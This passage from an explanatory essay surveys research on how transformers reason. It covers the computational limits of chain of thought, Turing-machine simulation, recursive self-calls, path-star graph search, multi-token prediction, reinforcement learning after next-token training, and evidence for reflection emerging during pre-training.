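&1 \wedge \neg(1 \wedge (0 \vee 1)) \\
&1 \wedge \neg(1 \wedge 1) \\
&1 \wedge \neg 1 \\
&1 \wedge 0 \\
&0
\end{aligned}
$$

For each line, the network has to find an operation whose inputs are already known, look up the result and copy everything else. Deeper nesting adds more lines without making any of them harder. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that a five-layer transformer of fixed width can do this for arithmetic expressions of any length, although its parameters need more digits for longer ones. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number. Logical formulas are the case modulo 2, where ¬x is 1 − x, x ∧ y is xy, and x ∨ y is 1 − (1 − x)(1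 − y).

Now suppose that the model has to answer at once. It can still evaluate formulas with more levels of brackets than it has layers, because it doesn't have to use a separate layer for each level. Some formulas have shortcuts. For example, "0 ∧ (…)" is 0 whatever the brackets contain. The network can also start on the outer part of a formula before it has computed the inner value, by working out the result for both 0 and 1. With this method, a formula of a million symbols takes a few dozen rounds instead of up to a million.

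A few dozen is more than five, and the number grows with the length of the formula. Feng and colleagues proved that if TC0 and NC1 are different complexity classes, then for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows polynomially with the length of the expression, there is a length at which no weights get every expression right. A chain of thought gets around this limit because each written token is fed back into the first layer, so the depth of the whole computation, which they call "effective depth", grows with the length of the chain.

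Memory matters as well as a loop. Feng and colleagues showed that constant-size recurrent networks, an older design with an internal loop, cannot produce the same written solutions. A recurrent network has to carry everything it has read in a fixed-size memory, which cannot hold an arbitrarily long expression, whereas a transformer can look back at the text.

Checking a written solution takes less depth than producing it. In the example, each line has to follow from the one above, but no check depends on the result of another, so a network could make them all in the same pass and then combine the results. Even if the sceptic is right that a forward pass has no loop, a single pass could still find a mistake in a long written argument, as long as each step is small. The lack of a loop does limit how well a pass can check an argument that skips many steps, and the network can't check reasoning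 this way if it never wrote it down.

### How many written steps are enough?

The computational power of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input length $n$. The table gives the main results, all for transformers with logarithmic precision.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve | Type of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax or averaging |
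| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 | Softmax |
| About $n$ | Includes every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one reading | Averaging |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) | Averaging |
| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can compute | Softmax |

Real models use softmax attention, which gives every earlier token some weight. Averaging attention is an idealisation that gives equal weight to the tokens with the highest score and none to the others. The results for $n$ steps and for polynomially many steps come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). The paper also changes the standard design in two smaller ways, by preventing a token from attending to itself and by letting each layer rescale a selected part of a vector instead of the whole.

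Writing $\log n$ steps adds nothing because a wide circuit can check every possible chain of steps at once. Suppose the input has a million tokens and the network writes 20 steps, each a 0 or a 1. There are only $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible chains. The circuit can check in parallel whether each step of each chain is what the network would have written, and keep the only chain that passes. Checking is shallow, so this needs no more depth than before. With a million steps, there would be $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible chains, far too many for a circuit of polynomial size to check. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only a looser limit for $\log n$ steps, that such a transformer can solve nothing beyond what a computer with logarithmic memory can solve. Later work tightened this limit to TC0.

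### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is a simple model of a general-purpose computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. Any algorithm can run on such a machine, including any recursive one.

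To imitate this machine, a transformer has to do without a tape, because it cannot go back and change a token. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution is to write a log, with one token for each step of the machine. The token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Suppose that the head starts at cell 0 and the log so far is:

1. Write 1, move right.
2. Write 0, move right.
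3. Write 1, move left.

To produce the fourth entry, the network must determine which symbol is now under the head. It first adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1, which puts the head at cell 1. It then locates the most recent step at which the head was there, step 2, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote at that step, a 0. (If the head had never been at cell 1, the cell would still hold its original content.) Finally, the network uses the state and the symbol to look up the rule and writes the next token.

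Attention computes averages rather than sums, so it can't add up the head's moves directly. If the head is at cell 4, its average move is 0.5 after 8 moves but 0.25 after 16, and the network has to recognise these as the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal pair the average $x/i$ with $1/i$, where $i$ is the number of moves, form the vector $(x/i,\, 1/i,\, -x/i,\, -1/i)$ and rescale it to length 1, which cancels the $i$. Both visits to cell 4 then give the vector $(4, 1, -4, -1)/\sqrt{34}$. Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 only if the cells are the same, and attention compares dot products, so it can find the earlier visit.

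The transformer simulates one step of the machine with each token it writes, so a polynomial number of tokens is enough to solve any problem in P. With that many tokens, it can't solve problems outside P, because an ordinary computer could simulate it in polynomial time.

A machine that can run any program can also run programs that take their own code as input. Aaronson notes that nobody had to add this ability to electronic computers, because it follows from their ability to run any program. The simulation theorem therefore allows for a transformer that represents itself, but the log of a Turing machine need not contain anything about the transformer.

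### Where written steps help in practice

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models from 2024, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For direct answers, the models could write only 32 tokens, or 64 on harder mathematics, which left little room for intermediate steps. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of questions about science and general knowledge. On programming, it raised accuracy by 23 points for the largest model and lowered it by 29 for the smallest, which Kurtulush could not explain.

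Written reasoning helped more on problems with more steps. On school word problems, the largest model's accuracy when answering directly fell from 54 per cent with one step to 7 per cent with seven or more, while its accuracy with written reasoning fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. The group with seven or more steps had only 14 problems, but harder mathematics showed the same pattern. Memorised answers don't explain the benefit, because it was still 60 to 65 percentage points when Kurtulush used versions of the word problems with new names and numbers.

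The problems are much too small for the fixed-depth limit to explain this result. The word problems take two to eight steps, and these models have between 28 and 64 layers. Chen, Peng and Wu proved a depth limit in 2024 that does not depend on an unproved conjecture, but Kurtulush calculates that it would affect these models only for inputs of more than $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. The networks probably have enough layers for most of these problems but have not learned to use them well. Written reasoning also gives a model more computation in total, and the experiment could not separate the effect of this from the benefit of storing intermediate results. The percentages are a poor guide to today's leading models, which are much stronger.

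### Models that call themselves

A long chain of thought keeps every intermediate step and eventually fills the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) avoids this by giving a model two extra commands. A call pauses the current text and starts a new one containing only a sub-problem. A return discards the new text and passes its answer back to the paused one. Each call can make further calls. In the formula above, a model could call itself on the left half and get 1, call itself on the right half and get 0, and then only have to work out 1 ∧ 0.

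Recursive calls can exponentially reduce the context a model needs. With a context of length $S$, an ordinary chain of thought can solve only problems that take up to roughly $S^2$ steps, whereas Yang and colleagues proved that recursive calls can solve any problem that takes up to $2^{O(S)}$ steps. A model that periodically summarises its work and deletes the rest falls in between, as does one that can nest its calls only to a fixed depth. But the context still has to hold the input, and recursion doesn't save time. The model may need exponentially many nested calls, and may solve the same sub-problem many times.

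Yang and colleagues trained small models to evaluate positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board by searching through possible moves. The recursive model reproduced the whole search correctly on 92 per cent of new positions, compared with 73 per cent for a model using an ordinary chain of thought. Both models got nearly all the final answers right on these positions, so the ordinary model often reached the correct answer through a faulty search. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, the recursive model reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 1 per cent. They also fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to solve logic puzzles by trial and backtracking. It got 64 per cent right on puzzles harder than its training examples, while much larger models without this training were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

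Yang, Li and colleagues found in *How Recursive Language Models Generalize* that recursive models and ordinary chain of thought do about equally well on problems like those in training, but that chain of thought gets much worse on longer or more deeply nested expressions. This may be because the two methods give the network different text to work from. For example, an intermediate value may happen to equal the final answer throughout the training data, so a network using chain of thought learns to copy it. A recursive model can't learn to do this if the value is not in its current text.

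An ordinary program outside the network does the pausing and resuming here, but the network's output determines when a call is made, what the sub-problem is and how the answer is used. These are the parts that require an understanding of the problem, which counts against a sceptic who credits the outside program with the recursion. The model doesn't need to represent itself to do any of this, and neither does the factorial program.

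### Limits of the theorems

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A real model has a finite context, so, like a laptop with finite memory, it is not strictly a Turing machine.

The claim that one pass cannot evaluate every formula also depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different, which nobody appears to have proved. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open question whether TC0 contains all of P, and therefore NC1. In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). P versus NP was still unsolved on 28 November (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026). The proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

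Widely held conjectures can also turn out to be false. *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that independent researchers began to examine the result. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be the same, that would weaken only the sceptic's case, because a single pass could then do more than theorists expect. The theorems about what transformers can do with a long chain of thought don't depend on any conjecture.

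The limits apply to trained models as well, because if no weights can solve a problem, training cannot find any that do. Those positive theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out by hand the weights that let a transformer simulate a Turing machine, and as they point out, it does not follow that a transformer can learn to use its written steps in this way.

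## Does training on the next token find multi-step strategies?

Whether training finds weights that carry out a multi-step strategy depends heavily on how much of the strategy the examples spell out. Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that even a linear predictor can learn the strategy if the training texts contain every step. A linear predictor scores each candidate next token with a weighted sum of the earlier tokens and outputs the candidate with the highest score.

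A linear predictor cannot work out in a single step whether exactly one of two bits, $x$ and $y$, is 1. It can if it first writes an intermediate token $a$, which is 1 if $x + y \geq 2$ and 0 otherwise, and then answers 1 if $x + y - 2a \geq 1$. Both steps use linear predictors, but setting $a$ to 0 or 1 between them adds the nonlinearity that a single weighted sum lacks. With enough such steps, a linear predictor can reproduce any Turing machine computation with only a polynomial increase in length. Each written step is also a training target, so the predictor learns many easy rules instead of one hard one. Malach concludes that for every efficiently computable function, there is a set of training texts from which a linear next-token predictor efficiently learns to approximate that function.

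Malach's proof relies mainly on the condition that the training texts come from a predictor that already carries out the computation and writes down its steps. The theorem therefore shows that next-token training can learn a recorded method, not that it can find one.

Malach measures the size of this requirement with "length complexity", the smallest number of written tokens that a given kind of predictor needs to compute every function in some class. For example, the parity task is to determine whether a hidden subset of $n$ bits contains an odd number of 1s. Training methods based on gradient descent need on the order of $2^n$ steps, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 bits, if they get only the bits and the answer. A linear predictor can learn parity efficiently if each training text includes roughly $\log n$ intermediate tokens. Malach also considers predictors that can take the parity of up to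 $k$ bits in one step. They need only about $n/k$ tokens, but the computation needed to train them grows exponentially with $k$. More detailed training texts can thus make training easier, but Malach acknowledges that such data may be costly or impossible to obtain.

When the training data do include worked steps, the effect is large. Malach trained a simple network with no attention on worked multiplications of four-digit numbers, and it got 96.9 per cent of new problems exactly right. GPT-4, a far larger model without this training, got 5.3 per cent.

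Unlike multiplication, search involves wrong turns. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from written traces and apply it to new graphs. Depth-first search follows a path until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch. Giving up a failed branch is one component of reflection, although here a fixed rule determines when to do it. The proof also requires carefully curated traces, which most published text lacks. A harder question is what next-token training learns from text that omits the search.

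### A graph with five arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to answer this question. A path-star graph has a central node with several arms of equal length, like this one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
7 &\to 31 \to 4 \to 58 \to 16 \\
7 &\to 22 \to 90 \to 13 \to 45 \\
7 &\to 64 \to 8 \to 71 \to 39 \\
7 &\to 50 \to 27 \to 85 \to 2 \\
7 &\to 19 \to 66 \to 10 \to 94
\end{aligned}
$$

The network receives the 20 edges in random order (8 → 71, 7 → 22, 10 → 94 and so on), followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 39. It has to output the path 7, 64, 8, 71, 39. Every graph has new, arbitrary numbers, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

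Only the choice of 64 needs a search. Five edges leave node 7, and nothing about them shows which one leads to 39, whereas every later node on the path has a single edge to follow. Searching backward from 39 is easy and takes three look-ups. The only edge into 39 comes from 71, the edge into 71 comes from 8, and the edge into 8 comes from 64.

Teacher forcing leads the network away from this solution. When it has to predict 8, its input already contains 64 from the correct answer, so it only has to find the edge that begins with 64. The same trick works for 71 and 39. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the trick, the loss on these three tokens is almost zero, so only the token 64 still trains it to trace the arm back from the goal. A network that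 guesses among the five neighbours has a loss of ln 5, about 1.61, on that token.

That one token provides little guidance for training because partial progress doesn't improve the prediction. Suppose the network could use any of ten operations for each of the three look-ups. Only one of the 1,000 combinations finds the right arm, and a combination with only two correct look-ups is typically no better than a guess, so training has no partial success to build on. Under assumptions that formalise this all-or-nothing situation, Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of look-ups.

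Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs of one shape, including a pre-trained GPT-2 and Mamba, a recurrent design that isn't a transformer. The networks fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, 20 per cent of the time with five arms. To check that the cheat was responsible, the researchers started the answer with a random neighbour of the central node. In nearly all settings, the networks then followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

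The networks could represent the solution, since even those without pre-training learned the task when the training answers ran backwards, from the goal to the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the earlier answer tokens in the input with a meaningless placeholder. Most networks trained this way couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, networks did learn the task fully, and they learned the later nodes before the earlier ones.

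I think this is the strongest evidence against the pre-training objective. The architecture can't explain the failure, which occurs at the first token, before errors can compound. The failure is consistent with Malach's theorem, because the steps that would help (39, then 71, then 8) don't appear in the text before the token that depends on them. The implications for ordinary text are less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that novels pose the same problem, since an author may have to invent a backstory before writing the conflict that the backstory later resolves, but they did not test this.

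### Changing the training signal

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found that small changes make the task learnable, mostly with ordinary next-token prediction and teacher forcing. One is to hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens during training. Another is to vary the goal, so that the network sometimes has to find the path to 39 and sometimes the path to a node partway along the arm. Finding 64 takes one look-up if the goal is 8 and two if the goal is 71. The network can learn the short version first and then extend it.

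Training on arms of different lengths also works, for the same reason. Neither this nor varying the goal prevents the cheat, so the cheat cannot be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard because it contains no easier versions of itself. In a further experiment that supports this, Frydenlund had networks first list the beginning and end of every arm in a fixed order, which requires following arms but not choosing between them. They learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. So the difficulty seems to be following an unwritten chain of edges, rather than planning as such.

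These successes were on small graphs, with at most five arms, and every method got worse as the arms became longer or more numerous. The results also depended on the set-up. With a fixed set of training graphs and the other original settings, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs. Frydenlund concludes that the path-star task is too fragile to support broad claims about next-token prediction. This fragility also makes it hard to say how often ordinary training will succeed.

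Training the network to predict further ahead can also help. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks to predict one additional token at each position. In the graph above, such a network would have to predict 8 as well as 64 while its input still ended at 7. On graphs with two arms, accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent. The networks still generated one token at a time when in use, so generating output this way had not caused the lower accuracy. For a simplified two-layer transformer, Huang and colleagues proved that the extra target trains the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to look up the node before it.

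They also tested a tree that branches at every node on the path, where the cheat is useless. Models trained only on the next token then began to learn the task and improved with more data, although predicting further ahead still worked better in most settings. The gap was much larger when the task was to find values that make a logical formula true. Next-token training reached 10 per cent accuracy on that task, while training on seven future tokens reached 87 per cent.

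Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed the training texts but not the network's design. They copied a later part of the answer to an earlier position, between special markers. In the example, the text after 7 might contain 8 and 71 between markers, and then continue with the normal answer from 64. This raised accuracy from 20 to 100 per cent on graphs with five arms, and from 5 to 100 per cent on graphs with twenty. The trained models did not need to write the inserted part when answering. On graphs whose two arms had twice as many nodes, the models stayed at 50 per cent when they answered directly, but reached 91 per cent when they first wrote an intermediate goal of their own.

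In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) changed both the training and the way the network runs. At selected points, the network feeds its internal vectors back in as input several times before it writes the next token, and training pushes each of these vectors to predict a different future token. Accuracy on standard 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles rose from 12.5 to 35.5 per cent. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because a comparison network that received the same number of blank "pause" tokens stayed at 12.5 per cent. On mazes, accuracy rose only from 18.5 to 21.5 per cent. Noci and colleagues did not test the path-star task.

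Models that aren't autoregressive can avoid this difficulty. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that an ordinary next-token model again did no better than chance on five arms, while several diffusion language models were nearly perfect. Diffusion models don't have to fill in an answer from left to right, and the useful training signal came from filling in the path backwards.

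### How deep an unwritten strategy can go

*The Depth Ceiling*, by Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), examines how many steps of an unwritten strategy a model can discover for itself. They used the same star-shaped graphs but asked only for the first node after the centre. This removes the cheat, since there are no later tokens to predict, but the model still learns only from whether its final answer is right. They measured depth as the number of nodes on each arm, so the graph above has a depth of four. They trained each model at a single depth, so it couldn't learn from easier cases.

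A model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing with at least one number of arms. This is a generous criterion, and the results were still low:

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with eight layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 5 |
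| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's success at depth three shows that next-token training alone can produce a short search. Bachmann and Nagarajan had not tried such short arms. At depth four, the small transformer failed however many arms there were, and making it larger did not help. It first learned to output some neighbour of the central node, then memorised its training graphs instead of learning to find the right neighbour.

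The number of layers doesn't explain this limit. Ma and Sojoudi proved that, with enough width, a transformer with $k$ layers can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, or 33 steps for eight layers. The small transformer reached only a fraction of the depth its design allows. For large pre-trained models, greater size mainly increased the number of arms they could handle. Qwen2.5-7B handled ten arms at depth three, which the small transformer couldn't do, but it failed at depth four.

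Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with its written reasoning switched off. They could not fine-tune the model, so its true limit may be higher than seven, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Other evidence suggests that unwritten reasoning is improving. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long people need for the tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing out any reasoning. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. Across frontier models, this time has been doubling roughly once a year, although the uncertainty range for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days. These times can't be converted into steps on a star graph, but the trend suggests that a limit measured in early 2026 may not last.

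Writing out the steps removed almost all of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the goal, the models solved graphs of depth twenty, the greatest depth tested, after only 20 training updates. As in Malach's theorem, the written answer splits one hard prediction into twenty easy ones. After further training that gradually removed the written steps, the small transformer could solve graphs with two arms perfectly up to depth six without writing the steps, which was deeper than any strategy it had found by itself.

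### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Large models trained directly on depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Yet models trained on depth five could solve some problems at all three depths, so they could carry out a longer search than they could learn from direct training. The greater depths only require more repetitions of the same look-up, but when a network starts training on them, its predictions don't improve until every repetition works.

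The models' mistakes also suggest that they had learned a real procedure. On graphs deeper than those in its training, 95 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors named a node on the correct arm but not the first one. In the example, this would be like answering 8 instead of 64. A model that works backwards from 39 would make this mistake if it stopped too soon, but one that guesses among the neighbours of node 7 would not. Whenever the small transformer had learned to solve graphs with more than two arms, its attention was also concentrated along the path from the goal back to the start.

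Transformers can learn to search much further ahead when they train on a mixture of depths. For *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) generated training graphs in which every search depth from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer transformer learned to choose the next node almost perfectly at all these depths. A network trained only on depths up to 12 also worked at depths 13 and 14, but no deeper.

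Saparov and colleagues then worked out how the network did it. For each node, the network stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged some of these sets. In the example, it might first store that 64 leads to 8 and that 71 leads to 39. Once it has also found that 8 leads to 71, it can combine these facts to derive that 64 leads to 39. Each merger can double the distance covered, so a few layers are enough for a long path. The network searched from all nodes at once, and nobody had shown it this algorithm.

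The main networks in this study could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, unlike ordinary language models. Saparov and colleagues also trained networks of the ordinary kind and found the same difficulty with larger graphs. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger networks did not solve the problem. Written depth-first search was easier to learn, but it also became harder on larger graphs. The quick success of Xu and colleagues is consistent with this, because tracing a star graph backwards involves no choices, while depth-first search requires keeping track of visited nodes and deciding when to turn back.

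Ordinary text contains problems of many depths, so in that respect it is closer to Saparov's mixture than to a single fixed depth. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) warns that artificial experiments can make models look worse than they are, just as memorisation can make them look better. For example, after training on the made-up fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model can often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language without writing down the intermediate step.

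But a mixture isn't enough if the hard cases are too rare. When Saparov and colleagues generated random graphs without controlling their depth, most needed a search of only one or two steps. Networks trained on these graphs were unreliable on deeper searches, including at depths that occurred in their training data. No one knows whether pre-training text has the right balance for any particular skill.

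### When worked examples are rare

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied a case in which only a minority of the training texts show the method. The task is again parity. Each text begins with a row of bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Most texts give the answer immediately. The rest write out the running product first. For the bits +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, they write +1, −1, +1, +1, −1.

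With 50 bits and worked solutions in a quarter of the texts, a model trained only on next-token prediction was still at chance after about ten million examples, when tested with greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, accuracy soon rose to 100 per cent, provided that the next-token training had run for long enough. The reinforcement learning used only a tiny fraction of the total examples. With 11 or 12 bits, next-token training alone eventually succeeded, so the obstacle was the amount of data and computation needed rather than an absolute limit.

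The networks failed even though they had already learned the worked method. When the program sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the networks wrote a full and correct solution about a quarter of the time. Otherwise they gave a one-token guess, which was right half the time, for an overall accuracy of 62.5 per cent. Good next-token prediction requires this mix of solutions and guesses, since a quarter of the training texts contained working.

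Greedy decoding hides the ability for a simple reason. Every worked solution starts by copying the first bit, and half of the short answers happen to equal the first bit too. Of all the texts, 25 per cent are therefore worked solutions that begin this way, and 37.5 per cent are short answers that do. After writing the first bit, the network gives stopping a probability of 0.6 and continuing a probability of 0.4, so it stops. More generally, if $p$ is the share of worked solutions, continuing is more probable only if

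$$p > \frac{1-p}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{3}.$$

The transformers in the experiments changed their behaviour at about this point.

Reinforcement learning increases the share of worked solutions. In the simplest version, the network generates answers and then trains on the correct ones. Nearly all the worked solutions are correct, but only half of the guesses are, so the ratio of worked solutions to guesses doubles with every round. The share of worked solutions goes from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$. A share of 25 per cent becomes 40 per cent after one round, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1 per cent, passing the threshold would take six rounds. The answers also get longer, although the training doesn't reward length itself. For a series of linear predictors, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the two stages together learn parity in a polynomial number of steps, as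 long as worked solutions are not exponentially rare.

Parity needs little depth, so Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiplication. When a tenth or a quarter of the texts included intermediate steps, greedy accuracy in successful runs rose from almost zero to 100 per cent after reinforcement learning. Someone who looked only at greedy answers would have concluded that reinforcement learning had created the skill. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small pre-trained model, on school mathematics problems of which only 5 per cent included worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on worked solutions throughout, and then higher. By the end, its solutions no longer resembled those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that it was drawing on its original pre-training.

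Reinforcement learning failed in the hardest multiplication setting, where the numbers had seven digits and only a tenth of the texts showed the working. None of the three networks had learned the step-by-step method during next-token training, so they produced almost no correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

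## Does reflection appear in pre-training, or only with reinforcement learning?

In the parity and multiplication experiments, reinforcement learning could only strengthen methods that next-token training had already taught. If reflection works the same way, base models should show some of it before anyone rewards them for it. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 suggested otherwise in January 2025, writing that reflection emerges from the model's interaction with the reinforcement learning environment. Their claim depends on what they meant by "emerges", a word researchers use in several ways.

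### What "emergent" has meant

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion, 80 per cent.

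Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from the choice of metric. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose the answer has four digits and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others. Its score is then $q^4$, and scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to digit accuracies of about 32, 53 and 95 per cent. On these assumptions, the model with 13 billion parameters already got about half the digits right. Krakauer and colleagues add that other researchers have questioned how many abilities the choice of metric explains.

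Krakauer and colleagues prefer a stricter definition of emergence, from the study of complex systems. Engineers can predict how a fluid flows from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without following individual molecules. The fluid's properties are emergent because this shorter description is enough. By the same standard, a language model's ability is emergent only if the network has formed some compact internal structure that explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. The ability doesn't have to appear suddenly. A high score is not enough to show that it is emergent, because training may have built up the behaviour piece by piece. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out. Krakauer and colleagues treat Othello-GPT as a possible case, but not an established one.

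People also call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it. The dispute about reflection needs something close to this sense, because it is about whether next-token training produces reflection before any later stage rewards it. Slow, predictable improvement during pre-training would answer that question as well as a sudden jump would. The stricter sense matters for the further question of whether a model that checks its work has one general way of checking or many local habits, and behavioural tests cannot settle that.

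### Planted errors and the word "Wait,"

The most direct evidence comes from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*. Researchers at Essential AI tested OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. They used 40 checkpoints of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, none of which had gone through reinforcement learning.

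The researchers built six datasets from existing tests. Two contain school word problems, one being a corrected version of the other. Two contain short computer programs, where the model has to work out the output from the input or the input from the output. The other two contain mixed reasoning puzzles and trivia questions. For situational reflection, the researchers used a stronger model, usually DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o, to plant the errors. For self-reflection, they used the checkpoint's own failed attempts, but only on questions that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong, so that all were tested on the same questions. In both cases, they added "Wait," after the flawed reasoning.

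In one task, for example, a program swaps two words, and the model must find the input that produces "avdropj gsd". A checkpoint of the largest model first answered with the output itself. After "Wait," it wrote that it thought its answer was wrong, and swapped the words. Another checkpoint, working on a puzzle with a planted error, continued with "we forgot the cow!" and then gave a new answer.

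Testing 40 checkpoints on six datasets gives 240 pairs. In 231 of them, the checkpoint got at least one problem right despite the planted error. The nine failures were all on the task of finding a program's input. When the flawed reasoning was the checkpoint's own, the number of successful pairs fell to 154, or 64 per cent.

Performance on planted errors also improved steadily with training. Accuracy had an average correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of each checkpoint's training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. But the 40 checkpoints come from only three model sizes, and neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so they are not 40 independent pieces of evidence.

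The often-quoted correlation of 0.76 applies only to errors that someone else supplied. For the models' own errors, the correlations for the six datasets range from 0.09 to 0.69 and average about 0.36. The rate at which checkpoints explicitly pointed out their own errors rose more consistently, with an average correlation of about 0.72. With more pre-training, the models became much more likely to point out their errors but only somewhat better at correcting them. The researchers suggest that self-reflection naturally develops before self-correction, but the models may also have been learning what people tend to write after the word "Wait".

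### Lucky second attempts

One success in a whole dataset is a very low threshold. Suppose a checkpoint had a 1 per cent chance, for whatever reason, of getting a failed question right on a second try. The self-reflection sets for the largest model include one of 50 word problems and one of 588 puzzles. The checkpoint would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success on the first set and a 99.7 per cent chance on the second. The count of 154 is therefore weak evidence by itself, although lucky corrections can't have been common, since the checkpoint corrected nothing in the other 86 pairs.

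Counting every correct answer as at least implicit reflection has a similar weakness, because a model that ignores the flawed reasoning would score higher just by getting better at arithmetic.

The results for explicit reflection answer much of this objection. For planted errors, correct answers that pointed out a mistake became more common as pre-training increased, and the correlation averaged about 0.76. The average was only about 0.20 for correct answers that did not mention a mistake. The main exception was trivia, where the model either can recall the answer or can't. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to identify explicit reflection and compared its labels with human judgements on three of the datasets. At least 95 per cent of the cases it labelled as explicit reflection were correct, but it missed between 24 and 39 per cent of the cases that people had marked. Some of the reflection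 classed as implicit was therefore explicit.

The researchers also varied the prompt on one set of word problems. They gave some checkpoints no trigger at all and others the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without a trigger, accuracy rose as pre-training went on, and the plain "Wait," gave results in between. Write $e$ for the share of answers in which the model reflects explicitly after "Wait,". Its accuracy was close to

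$$e \cdot a_{\text{told}} + (1 - e) \cdot a_{\text{untold}},$$

where $a_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the prompt admits a mistake, and $a_{\text{untold}}$ is its accuracy without a trigger, counting only correct answers that don't mention an error. To take invented figures, a model that reflects 40 per cent of the time, with accuracies of 60 and 20 per cent, would get 36 per cent right. So when a model itself wrote that something was wrong, it did about as well as when the prompt said so. That is difficult to explain if the model was only producing the phrases of self-correction. More pre-training increased $e$, which means that the models needed less and less of a hint.

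But the models reached their best results only when the experimenter added "Wait," which in ordinary prose usually means that something is wrong.

### Where the examples of correction come from

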